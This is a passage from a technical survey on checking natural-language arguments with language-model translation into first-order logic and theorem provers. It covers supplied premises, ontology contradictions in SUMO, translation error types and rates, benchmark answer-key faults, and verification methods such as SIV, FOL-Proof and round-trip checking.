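| | Claude alone | FoVer, no common knowledge | FoVer, with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (200 problems) | 54.5% | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| FOLIO (203) | 75.4% | 71.9% | 75.9% |
| REVEAL, MuSiQue questions (120) | 64.2% | 71.7% | 78.3% |
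| REVEAL, StrategyQA questions (120) | 75.8% | 53.3% | 68.3% |

Common knowledge helped most on the real model outputs. It made results worse on ProofWriter, where the rules often conflict with facts about the world. For example, knowledge about real animals can contradict a puzzle about imaginary ones. GPT-4o showed the same pattern.

FoVer did worse than Claude alone on StrategyQA, whose questions are often vaguely worded. This was partly because Pei and colleagues counted every program that failed to run as a wrong answer. With common knowledge included, 82.5% of the programs ran, and 82.8% of their verdicts were right.

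The improvement on FOLIO is surprising because its puzzles are supposed to be self-contained. It amounts to about eight problems, and some of it may come from faults in FOLIO. For example, one puzzle's official formulas include the fact that Lily is a customer, but its English text omits it. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) flagged about 39% of the entries in the part of FOLIO that Pei and colleagues used.

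Overall accuracy can hide a trade-off, because extra premises let more good arguments through and may let more bad ones through too. Noble and colleagues reported the two effects separately. They had Zephyr, a small open model, translate pairs of sentences and write formulas for relevant world knowledge, and then used Prover9 to test whether one sentence followed from the other. Two of their test sets asked only whether it did:

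| Pairs that Prover9 classified correctly | Without world knowledge | With world knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Word meanings, conclusion follows | 1.5% | 65.3% |
| Word meanings, conclusion doesn't follow | 100.0% | 34.8% |
| More general or specific wording, conclusion follows | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| More general or specific wording, conclusion doesn't follow | 90.9% | 54.6% |

World knowledge made Prover9 accept far more conclusions, but it didn't help it separate good arguments from bad ones. The average of the two rows for word meanings was about 51% without world knowledge and 50% with it, no better than guessing. For the other set, the average fell from 54% to 52%.

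A third set, about who is taller than whom, had even more lopsided results. With world knowledge, Prover9 was right about every pair in which the conclusion followed and wrong about every other pair. A contradiction between the supplied formulas and the premises would explain this, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. Noble and colleagues describe no test for consistency.

A stronger model would probably have done better than Zephyr, but the quality of the added knowledge still matters. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) tested the larger models Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss-120b on similar sentence pairs, without a prover. Accuracy improved by 3.87% to 8.5% when the models received commonsense statements only where these had been judged helpful. Statements that were too general sometimes caused errors, and the paper does not settle how to recognise the helpful cases without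 those prior judgements.

### Repairing an explanation until the proof succeeds

*Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) uses a prover's feedback to help a language model supply unstated premises. The system, Explanation-Refiner, starts with a human explanation of why a conclusion follows. For example, "a violin is an instrument" explains why a woman playing the violin is playing an instrument. The model translates the explanation into formal logic and drafts a proof for the proof assistant Isabelle. If a step fails, the model is given the failed step and rewrites the explanation, for up to ten rounds.

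With GPT-4, the share of explanations that Isabelle accepted rose from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, a set of everyday scenes with one-sentence explanations. On two sets of science questions, it rose from 12% to 55% (QASC) and from 2% to 37% (WorldTree, whose explanations have up to 16 sentences). The low starting figures partly reflect syntax errors in the translations.

Quan and colleagues also had people read the repaired explanations. The readers found false statements in only two, both from QASC, one written by GPT-4 and one by GPT-3.5. Most of these statements were overgeneralisations, such as "All tetrapods are defined to have four limbs", which is wrong because snakes are tetrapods without limbs. A few repaired explanations only repeated or paraphrased the premise and the conclusion. This never happened in e-SNLI and was more common in WorldTree, where the model had more to fill in.

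These results are encouraging, but the conclusions in both science sets came from correct answers, so true premises to support them were usually available. A checker also has to handle false conclusions. If a model keeps trying until it proves one of those, it must have added something false, misread the text or assumed the conclusion.

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version, Faithful-Refiner. It sends the problem to Vampire and the SMT solver CVC4 through Isabelle's hammer, and tests the premises for contradictions. With DeepSeek-V3, it ended with accepted explanations for 95% of e-SNLI problems, 90% of QASC and 73% of WorldTree, compared with 69%, 38% and 31% for Explanation-Refiner with the same model.

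Faithful-Refiner also has the language model check each "all" and "some" against real-world knowledge, to catch premises such as "all animals are mammals". When Quan and colleagues removed this check, DeepSeek-V3's success rates changed by at most 3 percentage points, but people who inspected the formulas found wrong quantifiers 6 to 10 percentage points more often. An overgeneral premise proves the conclusion just as well as an accurate one, so a high success rate doesn't rule out premises that are too general.

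### Writing the background in advance

A fixed background theory can't be tailored to a conclusion, because people wrote it before they knew which arguments it would support. One of the largest is SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology. An ontology is a formal description of kinds of things and how they relate. *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory* (Pease and Schulz, 2022) describes SUMO as having about 20,000 concepts and 80,000 statements written by hand.

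Researchers have combined SUMO with language models. In *Cross-validation of Answers with SUMO and GPT*, Lupu, Groza and Pease used SUMO with Vampire to check facts in GPT's answers. In *Formalizing Natural Language*, Thompson, Pease and colleagues (2025) translated policy documents into logic, added them to SUMO and used Vampire to look for contradictions the new text introduced.

A theory this large contains mistakes, and a contradiction anywhere in it could make a proof worthless. Provers usually can't find contradictions by searching the whole theory at once. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2017) therefore extracted 48,600 overlapping subsets from a first-order version of SUMO and ran the prover E on each for three seconds. E found contradictions in 653 subsets, and all of these contradictions depended on the same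 faulty definition of the union of two classes, which used "instance" where it needed "member". Without that definition, the researchers found no more contradictions, but the rest of the theory may still be inconsistent because about 85% of the original runs had timed out.

The same method found two contradictions in part of OpenCyc, another collection of commonsense knowledge. It found none in the Mizar library of formal mathematics.

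Pease and Schulz later used Vampire on 45,387 subsets of a newer SUMO and found a contradiction whose proof took 120 steps. The mistake was a rule that everything located in an air stream is a gas. A bird in an air stream is not a gas, so the repair limited the rule to *parts* of the air stream. They report finding a few contradictions in a typical year. SUMO is too large for model finders, so nobody can confirm that none remain.

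Consistency checking also misses false statements that contradict nothing else. *Improving the Competency of First-Order Ontologies* (2015) instead tested whether provers could derive particular true and false statements. The provers could derive "Organisms cannot be dead" from one version of Adimen-SUMO, a reworking of SUMO for first-order provers.

The same tests show how much a background theory can leave out. With ten minutes per question, Vampire could prove only 4 of the true statements from one first-order version of SUMO, and 89 from an early version of Adimen-SUMO. A general ontology could supply the general knowledge an argument needs, but not particular facts, such as that draft 7 is a paper. A person or a model would still have to supply those and match the argument's words to the ontology's concepts.

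### What a reviewer should see

A checker should first try to prove the conclusion from the stated premises alone. If that fails and it uses supplied ones, its verdict should name them: "Ada is a member, provided that draft 7 is a paper." The reviewer should also see the premises that the proof used and where each came from:

| Premise used in the proof | Source |
|---|---|
| Every paper's corresponding author is a member of the lab. | Stated, first sentence |
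| Draft 7's corresponding author is Ada. | Stated, second sentence |
| Draft 7 is a paper. | **Supplied** by the model |

A list like this makes some disguised conclusions easy to spot. If the model had supplied the conditional about Ada, the lab's rule would be missing from the list because the proof wouldn't have needed it. Existing systems produce much of this information. Faithful-Refiner keeps only the explanatory sentences that the proof used, and VeriCoT labels each supplied premise as coming from the context or from common sense. VeriCoT's judge rejected between 4% and 13% of the premises attributed to a document, so any premise attributed this way should come with the passage that supports it.

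A checker could also prompt the model for premises that would establish the opposite conclusion. For Ada, the model might generate the premises that she is only visiting and that visitors are not members. If the reviewer finds those premises just as believable, the original argument hasn't settled the question.

In some cases the checker should not supply the missing premises. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) found that models were good at recognising when the premises were insufficient for a conclusion, with an F1 score of about 0.93 whether one or four premises were missing. A checker could use this ability to report that an argument is incomplete and ask its author what they meant.

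## How often is the translation into logic wrong?

Published error rates for language models' translations range from about 1% to about 25% of statements, depending on the model, the text and what the researchers counted as an error. The human-written formulas used as answer keys also contain many errors.

### Choosing a vocabulary and translating into it

Before a model can write a formula, it needs a vocabulary of predicates, functions and constants, with an intended meaning for each. In their survey of the field, Brunello and colleagues call producing this vocabulary *ontology extraction* and writing the formula in a given vocabulary *logical translation*.

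Many sentences fit more than one vocabulary. The survey gives three correct formulas for "Every student passed some exam":

| Vocabulary | Formula |
|---|---|
| Students, exams and a relation "passed" | ∀x(Student(x) → ∃y(Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))) |
| Students and the property "passed some exam" | ∀x(Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x)) |
| Students, exams and grades | ∀x(Student(x) → ∃y∃g(Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g))) |

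Suppose the text continues, "Bo wrote every exam, so every student passed something that Bo wrote." A prover can confirm this inference with the first or third vocabulary, but not with the second, because its formula doesn't treat exams as objects. The third could also handle a later sentence about grades.

A bad choice of vocabulary can break an argument even if every formula is accurate on its own, for example when one formula uses Student and the next uses Pupil for the same thing. An error in translating the logic, such as a reversed arrow, makes the formula itself wrong, whatever its symbols are called.

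Vocabulary also complicates measurement. The usual test uses a solver to check whether the model's formula is equivalent to a reference formula, but the solver can only compare formulas that use the same symbols. It would classify the first two formulas in the table as not equivalent, although both are correct. Some researchers therefore give the model the vocabulary in advance. Their results don't measure how well the model chooses vocabulary itself, which it has to do when checking a new argument. Brunello and colleagues found no study that scored this choice directly.

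### Kinds of error

| Error | Sentence | Faithful formula | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connective | Some musicians love music. | ∃x(Musician(x) ∧ Love(x, music)) | ∃x(Musician(x) → Love(x, music)) |
| Quantifier | A turtle has a shell and can swim. | ∀x(Turtle(x) → Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)) | ∃x(Turtle(x) ∧ Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)) |
| Scope | Every child has a mother. | ∀x(Child(x) → ∃y Mother(y, x)) | ∃y∀x(Child(x) → Mother(y, x)) |
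| Negation | No visitor is a member. | ∀x(Visitor(x) → ¬Member(x)) | ¬∀x(Visitor(x) → Member(x)) |
| Direction | A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. | ∀x(Vacation(x) ∧ Scenery(x) ∧ Activities(x) → Relaxing(x)) | ∀x(Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x) → Scenery(x) ∧ Activities(x)) |
| Argument order | Bo supervises Ada. | Supervises(bo, ada) | Supervises(ada, bo) |
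| Vocabulary drift | Bonnie performs in school talent shows often. | PerformOftenIn(bonnie, talentShow), as in the premises | Perform(bonnie, talentShow) |
| Omission | In Love City, everyone is scared of animals, or loves animals, or both. | ∀x(InLoveCity(x) → Scared(x) ∨ Loves(x)) | ∀x(Scared(x) ∨ Loves(x)) |

Several of these errors come from published answer keys. The musicians and talent show errors are from FOLIO, and the vacation error is from MALLS, a set of about 28,000 sentences and formulas that GPT-4 generated. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) points out that the wrong turtle formula appeared as a correct example in the instructions for the people who checked part of MALLS. GPT-4.1 made the Love City error. The grading instructions in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describe another kind of error, in which one entity's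 property is assigned to a different entity.

Two of the wrong formulas are stronger than the sentences they translate, so using them as premises could let an invalid argument pass. The formula for "Every child has a mother" means that one person is the mother of every child, and the one for Love City applies to everyone everywhere.

### Sentences with more than one correct reading

Some apparent errors are legitimate readings of an ambiguous sentence. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, two reviewers with training in logic checked 275 FOLIO entries and 100 MALLS entries. They called an entry ambiguous if, with the vocabulary fixed, it had at least two defensible, non-equivalent translations. Brunello and colleagues report that 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries were ambiguous. Clark and Katz cite the same audit for a figure of "up to 48%", presumably from an earlier version.

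These percentages are approximate because ambiguity is partly a matter of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the reviewers disagreed about ambiguity in 10.2% of FOLIO entries and 13% of MALLS entries. The rate of ambiguity also depends on the text, and was only 8.4% among 213 logic exercises from a textbook course.

A few patterns recurred. "Either ... or" may or may not allow both. "Some pets are not mammals" may mean that at least one pet is not a mammal, or that at least two are not. "If" sometimes introduces a definition, as in a sentence that describes an organization as non-profit if it has a charitable purpose, pays its owners no profits and depends mainly on donations.

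The verdict can depend on which reading is chosen. Suppose someone argues from that sentence that a certain non-profit must rely on donations. The argument is valid if the sentence defines non-profits, but not if it gives just one of several ways to qualify as one. A checker that proves the conclusion under one reading should therefore report which reading it used.

### Why common measures mislead

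Syntax errors are the easiest translation errors to measure. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, 98–99% of GPT-5's formalizations compiled in Lean, which shows that they were well formed but not that they meant the same as the English.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often a translation compiles but has the wrong meaning. They built an agent from GPT-5.2 that could test its drafts in Lean, and had it translate 227 university-level mathematical statements. It produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of them. Two AI judges rejected 67 of these translations, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 were wrong, which is 23.8% of all the statements. Feedback from Lean helped the agent produce more translations that compiled, but the judges rejected nearly half of the additional ones because their meaning was wrong.

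Other measures compare a translation with a reference formula. Suo and Emami applied several of them to the mistranslation of "Holding companies hold several companies" in which every holding company holds *every* company:

| Measure | What it compares | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Matching runs of symbols | 0.76 |
| BERTScore | Numerical representations of the text | 0.87 |
| Smatch++ | The formulas drawn as graphs | 0.94 |
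| LE score | Truth tables that ignore quantifiers | 0.75 |
| Logical equivalence | Whether each formula entails the other | 0 |

The first four measures give this serious error a fairly high score. They can also give a correct translation a low score. For "Every country located in EU is an EU country", a model might merge the reference translation's predicates Country and InEU into one, CountryInEU. Brunello and colleagues calculated a BLEU score of only 0.18 for this harmless change. The LE score was 0.875, but LE also gives a perfect 1 to two formulas that differ only in whether they begin with ∀ or ∃.

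Another approach is to run a prover on the translated premises and check its answer, but wrong formulas can give the right answer. If the translation names the same thing differently in different sentences, the prover can't combine the premises and finds no proof of the conclusion or its negation. The checker then answers "Uncertain", which is marked correct whenever that is the official answer. The approach also doesn't distinguish a translation with one bad sentence from one in which every sentence is bad.

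Testing for logical equivalence avoids these problems when the translation and the reference use the same vocabulary and the reference is correct. However, a translation that omits an adjective scores zero, the same as one that reverses a rule.

### How SIV tests a translation

Suo and Emami designed Structural Inference Verification (SIV) to measure how wrong a translation is. It derives two sets of test statements, called probes, from a reference formula, and Vampire checks which probes the translation entails.

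*Positive probes* follow from the reference, so a correct translation must entail them all. *Contrastive probes* are either stronger than the reference or incompatible with it, so a correct translation must entail none of them. SIV creates contrastive probes by, for example, flipping a quantifier, reversing an arrow or dropping a condition. It keeps a probe only if Vampire confirms its intended relation to the reference.

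Suo and Emami's example is the sentence "Every car has a black, round wheel", with this reference formula:

∀x(Car(x) → ∃y(Wheel(y) ∧ HasWheel(x, y) ∧ Black(y) ∧ Round(y)))

Suppose that a translation leaves out Black(y). Its results on the five positive probes are:

| Positive probe | Entailed by the translation? |
|---|---|
| The whole reference formula | No |
| ∀x(Car(x) → ∃y Wheel(y)) | Yes |
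| ∀x(Car(x) → ∃y(Wheel(y) ∧ Black(y))) | No |
| ∀x(Car(x) → ∃y(Wheel(y) ∧ Round(y))) | Yes |
| ∀x(Car(x) → ∃y(Wheel(y) ∧ HasWheel(x, y))) | Yes |

One contrastive probe drops the condition Car(x), which turns it into the claim that everything has a black, round wheel. The translation is weaker than the reference, so it doesn't entail this or any other contrastive probe.

The score is 2a / (a + p + c), where a is the number of positive probes the translation entails, p is the total number of positive probes, and c is the number of contrastive probes it wrongly entails. Here the translation entails three of the five positive probes and no contrastive ones, so the score is (2 × 3) / (3 + 5 + 0) = 0.75. Both failed probes mention Black, so a reviewer can start by checking how the translation handles Black.

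The contrastive probes help detect translations that are stronger than the reference. The mistranslation about holding companies entails both of its positive probes, because whatever follows from the reference also follows from a stronger formula. But it also entails two of the four contrastive probes, which lowers its score to 4/6, or 0.67.

Suo and Emami tested the measures on FOLIO formulas that they had deliberately damaged. SIV gave an average of 0.44 to formulas that lacked a detail but kept their overall structure, and 0.05 to formulas whose structure was broken. BLEU wrongly scored the broken formulas higher, at 0.40 against 0.32, and BERTScore and Smatch++ also ranked them higher. Flipping a quantifier changes one symbol, while dropping a detail removes several, so the worse error can leave more of the text intact. Smatch++ gave an average of 0.86 to the exact negation of the reference.

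SIV can miss an error that none of its contrastive probes covers. One model's translation of "if" as "if and only if" received a perfect score, so Suo and Emami designed an additional kind of probe for that case. SIV was not clearly better than Smatch++ at distinguishing correct from incorrect translations by real models, although the comparison included only ten incorrect ones. SIV's scores also depend on the reference formula being correct.

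### Errors in the answer keys

The audit by Brunello and colleagues found incorrect reference formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. Of the 117 faulty FOLIO entries, 29 had syntax errors such as missing parentheses or misspelled symbols, and 88 had the wrong meaning.

The error rate per sentence is lower, because a FOLIO entry can be either a single conclusion or all the premises of a story, which average about six sentences. If each faulty story contains one mistranslated sentence, about 18% of the sentences are mistranslated. Suo and Emami found errors in 16 of 150 FOLIO premises, or about 11%.

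Such errors make models look worse than they are. On the original FOLIO, 50.9% of the translations by Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, were equivalent to the reference. On the corrected version, the figure rose to 74.2%. The reviewers also corrected the vocabulary given to the model, which may explain part of the gain.

Benchmarks for the proof assistant Lean have similar defects. These benchmarks test whether an AI system can prove a formal statement of a mathematical problem. Lean's kernel checks the proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used benchmarks and their modified copies, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 had machine-checked evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample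 to the supposed theorem. These numbers are not error rates, because many findings are only warnings and the same problem can appear in several copies.

Some of the defects come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A formula can therefore look right but mean something else. The formal statement of one combinatorics problem had contradictory premises, so a prover could derive the required conclusion without solving the problem. Another formal statement left out half of its problem, which was to determine when two quantities are equal. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that defects can raise or lower a system's score, since some make a problem trivial and others make it impossible.

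### Measured error rates

Suo and Emami audited real translations of 150 FOLIO premises. GPT-4.1 translated each premise twice, once with its own vocabulary and once with the reference vocabulary, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B translated each premise once with its own vocabulary. Of the 450 translations, 434 had valid syntax. A language model from a different family then flagged likely errors, and an expert labelled 121 translations, including all the flagged ones.

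This process confirmed 29 errors, or 6.7% of the 434 translations. Fourteen involved vocabulary and 15 were structural. The true rate may be higher, because the expert did not label most of the translations that the screening model passed.

Suo and Emami also cite a 2025 study by Brunello and colleagues for an accuracy above 90% when models receive a fixed vocabulary, but only one model in that study reached this figure, and on only one of the two datasets. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly translated 94% of 159 textbook exercises and 80% of 1,565 FOLIO premises. The other three models that wrote translations scored between 72% and 85% across the two sets. Faulty reference translations explain part of the difference between the datasets. Both o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini were repeatedly marked wrong on 302 FOLIO sentences, and the reference translation itself was wrong for 93 of them.

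The best evidence on the strongest models of 2026 comes from mathematics. Zhang and colleagues gave their 227 statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, allowing one attempt at each translation. The translations compiled 94.3% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and 96.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2, an older model acting as judge, rejected 54 of the compiled translations, but a further review found real errors in only 4 of these.

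Reviewers found four errors in 454 translations, which is less than 1%, but this is a minimum because they examined only the translations that the judge had rejected. The reviewers were also AI models, one of them Claude Opus 5.5 itself. University mathematics is more precise than most prose, so the rate for everyday arguments could be higher.

| Model | Text | Share wrong | Reference or reviewer |
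|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B | 434 translations of FOLIO premises | 6.7% | Expert, after a screening model (Suo and Emami) |
| o3-mini, vocabulary given | 159 textbook exercises | 6% | Validated formulas (Brunello and colleagues) |
| o3-mini, vocabulary given | 1,565 FOLIO premises | 20% | Original FOLIO formulas, some of them wrong (Brunello and colleagues) |
| Gemma 4 31B, vocabulary given | 275 FOLIO entries, some with several sentences | 26% | Corrected formulas (Brunello and colleagues) |
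| Gemma 4 31B, vocabulary given | 100 MALLS sentences | 14% | Corrected formulas (Brunello and colleagues) |
| Agent built from GPT-5.2 | 227 mathematical statements, into Lean | 24%, and another 13% did not compile | Human reviewers (Zhang and colleagues) |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | The same 227 statements | At least 1%, and another 4–6% did not compile | AI reviewers (Zhang and colleagues) |

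Ambiguity inflates some of these error rates, because a reference formula records only one reading of a sentence. When Brunello and colleagues counted only unambiguous entries, Gemma's error rate fell from 26% to 17% on FOLIO and from 14% to 6% on MALLS.

### From one sentence to a whole argument

At the 6.7% error rate from Suo and Emami's audit, the chance of translating all the sentences in a ten-sentence argument correctly is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, if errors are independent. Errors probably cluster in difficult arguments, which would leave more of the others free of errors. But an error rate for single sentences can miss vocabulary drift between them, which would lower the chance of a correct translation. The drop is milder in MATP's results on FOLIO, where 88.3% of sentences were translated correctly and 70.9% of verdicts were correct.

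An error in the translation doesn't always make the verdict wrong, because the proof may not use the faulty sentence. When an error does affect the verdict, it more often blocks the proof of a conclusion that does follow than allows the proof of one that doesn't, because the formulas used in each step of a proof have to match exactly.

The argument about Ada shows why. Its premises are ∀x(Paper(x) → Member(author(x))), Paper(d) and author(d) = ada, and its conclusion is Member(ada). The names of predicates, constants and the function occur ten times in these formulas. Replacing any one of these occurrences with a new name makes the proof impossible.

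Now suppose the text says draft 7 is a preprint, so the second premise is Preprint(d) and the argument is invalid. Changing a single name would make it valid only if the change replaced Preprint with Paper in the second premise or Paper with Preprint in the first. A random error is unlikely to do either.

The results of Kim and colleagues fit this pattern. In the basic version of their experiment, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the formalization and the proof. When they answered "True" or "False", they were right 94–98% of the time. Their overall accuracy on FOLIO was only 85–87%, so most of their mistakes were failures to answer "True" or "False" when one of those was correct. The models may also have been cautious.

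This asymmetry makes a positive verdict more reliable than the error rates suggest. As a second illustration, suppose that 80% of a model's arguments are valid, and that a checker accepts 90% of the valid ones and 5% of the invalid ones. For 1,000 arguments, the results would be:

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 720 | 10 |
| Not accepted | 80 | 190 |

An accepted argument is then valid in 720 of 730 cases, or 98.6%. An argument that the checker does not accept still has a 30% chance of being valid, so failing the check is much weaker evidence. These percentages also depend on the share of arguments that are valid. If only 20% were, the same checker would accept 180 valid arguments and 40 invalid ones, and an accepted argument would be valid 82% of the time.

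The 5% is the most doubtful of these assumptions, because real translation errors are not random. A model that confuses two words will usually confuse words with similar meanings, such as "paper" and "preprint", and confusing those two would make the invalid argument about Ada pass. A translator that sees the conclusion may also favour the reading that supports it. If such errors raised the share of invalid arguments that pass from 5% to 20%, the 98.6% in the example would fall to 94.7%.

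## Can a translation be checked when no correct version is available?

SIV and most other measures of translation errors need a reference formula. A checker that receives a new argument has none, so it must compare the translation with something else. The main options differ in what they trust:

| Method | What it trusts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Derive the sentence's possible readings from a grammar and compare | The grammar, and the rules that turn its output into formulas | A reading that the grammar allows but the author didn't mean |
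| Translate the formula back into English and compare | The model that translates back | An error that survives the return trip |
| Test what follows from the formula | The model that predicts what should follow | A misreading that also affects the predictions |
| Have a model judge the formula | The judge | Small errors in long formulas |
| Translate several times and look for agreement | Differences between the translators' mistakes | A mistake they share |
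| Have a person read the formula | The reader's attention and expertise | Unfamiliar conventions |

### Comparing the formula with a grammar's readings

No language model takes part in the verdicts of FOL-Proof, the system that Clark and Katz built. It relies on the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar that linguists wrote by hand. For the sentence "Every student read a book", it works as follows:

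1. FOL-Proof checks that the model's formula is well formed.
2. A parser applies the grammar to the sentence. The result records who read what, but leaves the order of "every" and "a" open.
3. Another program lists each order of the quantifiers that the parse allows.
4. Fixed rules convert each of these readings into a formula.
5. FOL-Proof matches the predicate names in the model's formula to the words of the sentence, and Z3 tests whether the formula is equivalent to one of the readings.

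This sentence has two readings:

| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every student read a book, though not necessarily the same one. | ∀y(Student(y) → ∃x(Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x))) |
| There is one book that every student read. | ∃x(Book(x) ∧ ∀y(Student(y) → Read(y, x))) |

FOL-Proof certifies a formula that is equivalent to either of these. It would reject ∀y∀x(Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x) → Student(y)), "anyone who read a book is a student", because Z3 can show that it is equivalent to neither. FOL-Proof rejects a formula only after checking every reading that its rules can convert. It abstains if there are too many readings or if Z3 runs out of time. Each certificate records the parse, the reading and the rules used, so a person can recheck them.

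Some sentences also have several parses. In "Every student saw a teacher with a telescope", either the students used the telescope or the teacher had it, and each parse allows more than one order of the quantifiers.

### What certification costs

Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on three standard sets of puzzles and on LongFaithCheck, a set of 2,000 longer sentences with formulas, half of which contain one deliberate error. FOL-Proof classified all 2,000 correctly. On translations written by three small open models, its verdicts matched the benchmarks' formulas 99.7% to 100% of the time. It scored 100% on ProofWriter, but this test covered only sentences that the conversion rules can handle. When given the correct formulas for all of ProofWriter's sentences, FOL-Proof certified 77.8% and abstained on the rest.

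They also tested a simple rule-based reasoner that answered a question only if FOL-Proof had certified the translations of the question and every premise. For comparison, they ran the reasoner on the first translation it could process, with no check, and on a mixture of certified translations where available and unchecked ones elsewhere.

| | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
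| Questions | 20,058 | 19,021 | 9,000 |
| No check: right, out of all questions | 76.5% | 85.3% | 51.1% |
| No check: right, out of those answered | 85.2% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Gate: right, out of all questions | 25.5% | 70.2% | 56.7% |
| Gate: right, out of those answered | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixture: right, out of all questions | 79.0% | 92.8% | 87.4% |
| Mixture: right, out of those answered | 88.0% | 96.1% | 100% |

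Every answer given with the gate was right, but three quarters of the ProofWriter questions went unanswered, because one uncertified premise is enough to leave a puzzle unanswered. The mixture gave the most right answers on every set, but the gate is a better choice when a wrong answer is much worse than none.

A rejection can also help the model correct itself. Clark and Katz gave a model three more attempts at each of 500 rejected formulas. When told only that the formula was wrong, the model produced a certified one in 4.8% of cases. With a short diagnosis, such as a wrong quantifier, the rate rose to 22.8%. It reached 62.6% when the model also saw the grammar's closest formulas, but the model could then copy one of them even if the author meant a different reading.

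### How far FOL-Proof's results apply

The puzzles use simple, controlled English. Ordinary prose would cause many more abstentions, because a long sentence can have thousands of parses and the number of possible quantifier orders grows even faster. FOL-Proof's logic also lacks functions and equality, so it would reject two of the formulas about Ada unless someone first replaced author(x) with a relation.

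The conversion rules differ between benchmarks. In RuleTaker, for example, "the cat" names one animal, while in PrOntoQA "cat" is a property. A language model helped to write a set of rules for each benchmark, and Clark and Katz tested the results. A new kind of text would need its own set, and a mistake in that set could affect every certificate.

FOL-Proof can also reject good translations. It matches different forms of a word, such as "saw" and "see", but not synonyms. It would also reject a formula that harmlessly merges "country" and "in the EU" into one predicate. It skips readings that its rules can't convert, so it could reject a correct formula for one of those readings.

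Its false acceptances on the models' translations all involved readings that the grammar allows. There were 52, of three kinds:

| Sentence pattern | Reading that FOL-Proof accepted | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| As are not B. | Not all As are B. | 42 |
| Some A is not P. | No A is P. | 5 |
| Some A sees every B. | For every B, some A sees it. | 5 |

Clark and Katz consider the last kind a legitimate reading but note that speakers wouldn't normally mean the other two, which can change a verdict. For example, if a text states that some draft is not finished and the formula means that no draft is finished, a prover can conclude that draft 7 is unfinished, which doesn't follow from the text.

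The translators were also far weaker than current models. Only 23% of their translations of LongFaithCheck were correct, and many of the rest weren't valid formulas. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be subtle, such as choosing the wrong reading of an ambiguous sentence, which FOL-Proof can't catch.

### Translating back into English

Any language model can translate a formula back into English, so this kind of check works for text that no grammar covers. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, have the model translate a sentence into logic, the formula back into English, and that English into logic again. Z3 then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. The researchers tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, the formulas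 matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law.

Comparing the two formulas has a serious weakness, because they will match whenever the second and third steps are accurate, whatever mistake the first step made. Suppose the first step turns "every paper's corresponding author is a member" into ∃x(Paper(x) ∧ Member(author(x))). The second step accurately translates this back as "some paper's corresponding author is a member", and the third accurately translates that sentence into the same wrong formula. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a condition lost in the first step can go unnoticed this way.

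Clark and Katz's experiments suggest that this happens often. They used small models to run a similar round trip on correct formulas and on copies with one deliberate error. On ProofWriter, the check accepted 90% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22% of the altered copies. On PrOntoQA, the figures were 94% and 16%. On LongFaithCheck, it rejected about 99% of both, presumably because the models could rarely reproduce such long formulas.

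Comparing the two English sentences tests the first step more directly, since "some paper" differs from "every paper". Amrollahi and colleagues did this with a small model trained to recognize whether one text follows from another. Before any repairs, the model flagged a likely change of meaning in 15% of the rules whose formulas matched and 24% of those whose formulas didn't. Matching formulas are therefore some evidence of a good translation, probably because a difficult rule is hard to translate at every step. The hardest rules had exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depended on something else.

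One of the researchers also read the formulas for 25 rules without knowing Z3's verdicts. One of the 14 formulas for rules that had passed got a detail wrong, as did three of the 11 for rules that had failed. Chance could easily explain that difference. The other eight failed rules had faithful formulas, so failures often came from the later steps rather than the formula.

When the formulas don't match, the system has a model identify the step that went wrong and redo it, for up to three rounds. This raised the share of matching rules to between 79% and 86%. The small comparison model still flagged 15% of the matching rules, so by that measure the newly matching ones were about as reliable as the others. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step and nearly always picked the first one. When Claude identified the step instead, GPT-5.2's formulas matched for 91% of the traffic rules and 95%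 of the wildlife rules. Some of these repairs change only the back-translation or the second formula, leaving the formula that a checker would use unchanged.

### Testing what follows from a formula

A wrong formula usually implies something that the original sentence doesn't, or fails to imply something that it should. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes criteria from the philosophers Peregrin and Svoboda, who judge a formalization by the inferences it supports, and notes that automated provers could apply these criteria.

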